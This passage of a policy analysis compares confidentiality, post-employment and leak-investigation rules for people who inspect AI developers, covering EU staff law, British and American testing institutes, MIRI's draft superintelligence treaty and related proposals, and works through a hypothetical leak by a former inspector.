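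Former officials must also report any job, paid or unpaid, that they plan to take within two years of leaving, and the institution can forbid it. The European Parliament's *Communication on the publication of information concerning the professional activities* sets out this rule in its report for 2022. The institution can forbid a job if it relates to the official's work in the last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests. This power would clearly cover an AI Office evaluator who moved to a developer they had just tested.

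The Commission's disciplinary office, IDOC, investigates suspected breaches. In 2016 it registered 75 cases, eight of which concerned confidentiality rules. It closed 79 cases of all kinds that year, and 21 of them ended in sanctions. These figures are old and don't concern AI, but they show that the Commission was regularly using its procedure for confidentiality breaches. An official found guilty can lose their job, and a retired one can temporarily lose part of their pension.

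The EU must also compensate people for damage that its institutions or staff cause while performing their duties. Stanley Adams, an employee of the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission documents about the company's anticompetitive practices in 1973. The Commission later gave the company copies that helped it identify him, and did not warn him that he risked prosecution. Switzerland imprisoned him. In 1985 the European Court of Justice held that the Commission had breached its duty of confidentiality and had to pay half of his losses. He bore the other half, partly because he had not told the Commission that the documents could identify him. The OPCW's exemption from liability would apply to a similar claim by one of its informants.

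### British and American testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. Both are government bodies, so general rules for government employees apply to their staff. A contract with a developer can add stricter terms.

In Britain, the Civil Service Code forbids officials to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. Breaking the code can lead to dismissal but is not in itself a crime. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes some damaging disclosures criminal, in areas such as defence, intelligence and international relations. It has no category for a company's trade secrets, so it probably wouldn't cover a leaked training method, though it would cover a leaked intelligence report about the same developer. Separate rules on jobs after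 government service can impose conditions, including a waiting period, for up to two years, but the government has little power to enforce them on someone who has already left.

American law protects companies more directly. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a trade secret learned at work, without legal authority, can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. But the Act refers to someone who *is* a federal officer or employee, so it may not cover a tester who discloses secrets after resigning. The general laws against stealing trade secrets could still apply. Federal post-employment rules mostly limit former employees' lobbying of their old colleagues, and would not normally stop a CAISI tester from joining a developer.

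A developer that distrusts these arrangements can refuse to take part or offer less access. Under a treaty it would lose that option, so the confidentiality rules for staff would have to be stronger than those the institutes need.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, argues that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. Four of its researchers wrote the most detailed draft discussed here, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. A Coalition Technical Body would handle the technical work under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.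 The researchers acknowledge in the introduction that verification "risks leaking sensitive information".

Before a run that needs approval, the developer must supply all of its training code and data. Staff of the technical body may review this material under supervision, at the training site or through a secure channel, with logs suited to the sensitivity of the data and protection against copying. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both be at the site, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and approve the run in writing. They may not take data or storage devices away.

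An Information Consolidation division would receive tips, declarations and intelligence from governments, and would have to take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. During challenge inspections, inspectors would have to take "absolute care" of sensitive information and pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. Reports on interviews with researchers would have to keep as much confidential as possible.

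**US and Chinese access to the technical body's information** undermines much of this protection. The body must give both governments, unfiltered, everything it receives or generates that bears on compliance. Scher and colleagues expect both powers to insist on checking compliance themselves, which is plausible, since neither would rely on a summary the other might have influenced. But the rule conflicts with at least two other parts of the draft.

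One conflict in the draft concerns model weights. A developer must, on request, hand over copies of its model, including the final version. Another article bars member states from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. If a French company gave its weights to the technical body, the rule against withholding anything could send them to Washington and Beijing, while the rule on access would keep them on the body's computers. The draft does not specify which rule takes priority.

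The other conflict could endanger an informant's life. Suppose a Chinese engineer reports a hidden data centre in China. The technical body may reveal the engineer's identity only when strictly necessary, but it must send the report to the Chinese government. If only six people knew about the data centre, removing the engineer's name would offer little protection. The treaty should let the body delay or rewrite such a report, even when the recipient is a member of the Executive Council.

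The commentary on the draft suggests two remedies borrowed from intelligence agencies. One is to divide information into compartments, so that each person sees only a part. The other is the third party rule, under which anyone who receives a secret needs its owner's permission to pass it on. The draft's articles include neither, and the third party rule would be hard to combine with a duty to give two governments everything.

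The technical body may also share detailed information with member states or the public if its Director-General decides that this "may be necessary" to reduce the chance of human extinction. This is more flexible than the OPCW's release procedure, but a Director-General who thinks extinction is likely could justify releasing almost anything, and the information's owner has no right to object before the release.

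### Other proposals

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has its own draft treaty. *Article X*, on the book's website, covers information and challenge inspections in almost the same words as the MIRI agreement. It includes the same duty to protect secrets, the same phrase "absolute care" and the same protection for whistleblowers.

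The book's draft treaty and the MIRI agreement differ in two ways that affect secrecy. Under Article X of the book's treaty, officials of the treaty's agency carry out challenge inspections, so the agency could bind them all with the same staff rules, whereas the MIRI agreement leaves open who employs the inspectors. Article X also lacks the MIRI agreement's paragraph giving the United States and China everything unfiltered. The book's version is therefore safer for a developer in a third country, though the United States and China would find it harder to accept.

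Belfield proposes building an International AI Agency in five stages. Governments would run their first tests of advanced models, link their testing institutes in a network, and develop safeguards through international summits. The agency would then begin monitoring compliance and, finally, try out audits and inspections of data centres. National secrecy rules would therefore matter for years before international ones did. British and American testers might see the same model under quite different rules about what jobs they could take next, so the network could agree on a common promise for its testers long before anyone drafted a treaty.

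Belfield also cites a five-level scale for the security of model weights. In 2024 no developer met the third level, which is probably enough to stop criminal gangs and insiders. An inspector is an insider at every company they visit, so an agency that held weights would need at least that level.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues model their proposal on the OPCW but include no rules on staff secrecy, and they leave professional staffing and access for later work. They also suggest that unusual activity in a data centre should automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without any government having to accuse another. This would make secrecy rules more urgent, because inspectors would enter more sites, including some visited only because of a false alarm.

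### Laws and drafts compared

The table compares the EU's rules with the two most specific drafts. The EU column combines the AI Act, the procedural regulation and the general law on EU staff.

| Question | EU rules | Scher and colleagues | Article X of the book's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as secret? | Trade secrets, source code, security interests, classified material and professional secrets | Commercial, industrial, security and state secrets, without definitions | The same list |
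| What do staff promise? | Officials keep secrets for life; outside experts commit themselves separately | "Absolute care" in challenge inspections, but no personal promise | The same |
| What limits access? | Only strictly necessary data | Supervision and logs; no data leaves with inspectors, but developers hand over models on request | Both sides must approve the challenge inspection team |
| Who can release secrets? | The Commission, after hearing the owner's objection | The Director-General, if extinction risk may require it; the US and China receive everything | Inspectors pass only pertinent facts to the Council |
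| Who investigates a leak? | The Commission's disciplinary office | Nobody specified | Not in this article |
| What is the penalty? | Discipline, up to dismissal and reduced pension | None for staff | Not in this article |
| Who pays for the damage? | The EU, if its institutions or staff caused it | Nobody specified | Not in this article |
| Who may report wrongdoing? | Workers who report breaches of the AI Act, under the EU's whistleblower directive; EU officials, under separate staff rules | Anyone with credible information about a violation or a serious extinction risk | The same |

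The drafts go further than the EU by obliging states to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. They also cancel any contract that would prevent a protected report, so an inspector's secrecy agreement could not stop them from reporting a hidden training run. The protection covers reports to the coalition or a member state, but it would not clearly extend to an inspector who went to a newspaper.

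Scher and colleagues treat one kind of leak, the unauthorised disclosure of a whistleblower's identity, as a violation. They could have extended this to trade secrets with one more sentence. They claim in their commentary that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, but this is true only if the agency waives the person's immunity and a national law covers the disclosure. Their draft does not provide for waiving staff immunity or for national laws against leaks.

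### One leak under the strongest draft

Suppose the MIRI agreement is in force. A Japanese developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10^23 operations, using a secret method of ordering its training data that halves the cost. An American inspector reads the code on site in January, resigns in March and joins an American rival in April. In October the same method appears in the rival's code.

The visit follows the draft's procedure. A supervisor watches, the system logs which files the inspector opens, and the inspector leaves with no device or paper. But the recipe is half a page long, so the inspector can remember it.

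**The new job** is the first step the draft does not address. The draft contains no waiting period, no duty to report the move and no promise that outlasts the inspector's employment. It allows monitoring of the jobs of researchers who have worked on restricted topics, but reading someone else's code would probably not put an inspector in that group. The EU would have required notice of the job and could have forbidden it.

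Using the recipe may not count as disclosing it, and the OPCW annex has the same gap. Article 12 of the European Patent Convention, reproduced by IPPT, is a better model because it binds employees of the European Patent Office "neither to disclose nor to make use of" professional secrets, even after their employment ends.

A match would be easier to discover than it is today, because the rival must submit its own code before any run above 10^22 operations. An inspector who had read both companies' code might notice the match. But the draft does not specify what that inspector should do, and warning the Japanese developer would reveal something about the rival's code. The rival could also test the recipe in unchecked runs below the threshold, such as about a week's work on 16 advanced chips.

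The approved list makes the problem worse. The Japanese developer could use the recipe only because it was on the list, so the rival may use it too. If the list describes the recipe in detail and developers can read it, the list revealed the secret before the inspector arrived. Entries should therefore name the type of method without its settings, and the technical body should keep the details in a separate file.

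Japan has to make the complaint, because the draft does not let a company do so. The United States would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. It could answer that the agreement places no duty of secrecy on former inspectors. If Japan persisted, the Executive Council could act only by consensus, so the United States could block any decision against itself.

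Even a willing investigator would find the case difficult. The earlier example assumed one leak for every 30 independent discoveries by rivals. Suppose the rival hires the inspector in 50% of cases where the inspector leaked the method and in 2% of the others. The hiring is then 25 times as likely after a leak, so it raises the odds of a leak from 1:30 to 25:30, a probability of about 45%. If the log also shows that the inspector opened the right file, and this is 2.5 times as likely after a leak, the probability rises to about 68%.

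These invented figures would justify compensation under a "more likely than not" standard, but not punishment under a "beyond reasonable doubt" standard. They also don't account for the copies of the code that the technical body had sent to Washington and Beijing. Anyone with access there could have been the source, which weakens the case against the inspector. The draft has no common fund that could pay the developer anyway.

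A short article could fill the main gaps:

1. Nobody who inspects a developer under this agreement, whoever employs them, may disclose or use its secrets during the job or afterwards. This includes knowledge of what failed.
2. For three years after their last inspection, former inspectors must report any job with a developer before starting it. For the first two years, they may not work on methods of a kind they inspected.
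3. Each member state must make these duties binding on inspectors and on the companies that hire them.
4. If a developer gives reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, the Director-General must appoint an investigator from an uninvolved country within 14 days. No member of the Executive Council may stop the inquiry.

In the invented case, the inspector would have had to report the rival's offer in March. The technical body could then have told the rival to keep the inspector away from training data until the restriction ended in January two years later. If the rival ignored this, Japan could complain of a breach even if nobody could prove where the recipe came from.

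The last paragraph would be the hardest to negotiate, because the draft gives the United States and China a veto over almost everything else. They might accept an inquiry they could not block if it only established the facts and left punishment to the inspector's own country. The Japanese developer could then at least use the inquiry's finding in court against the rival.
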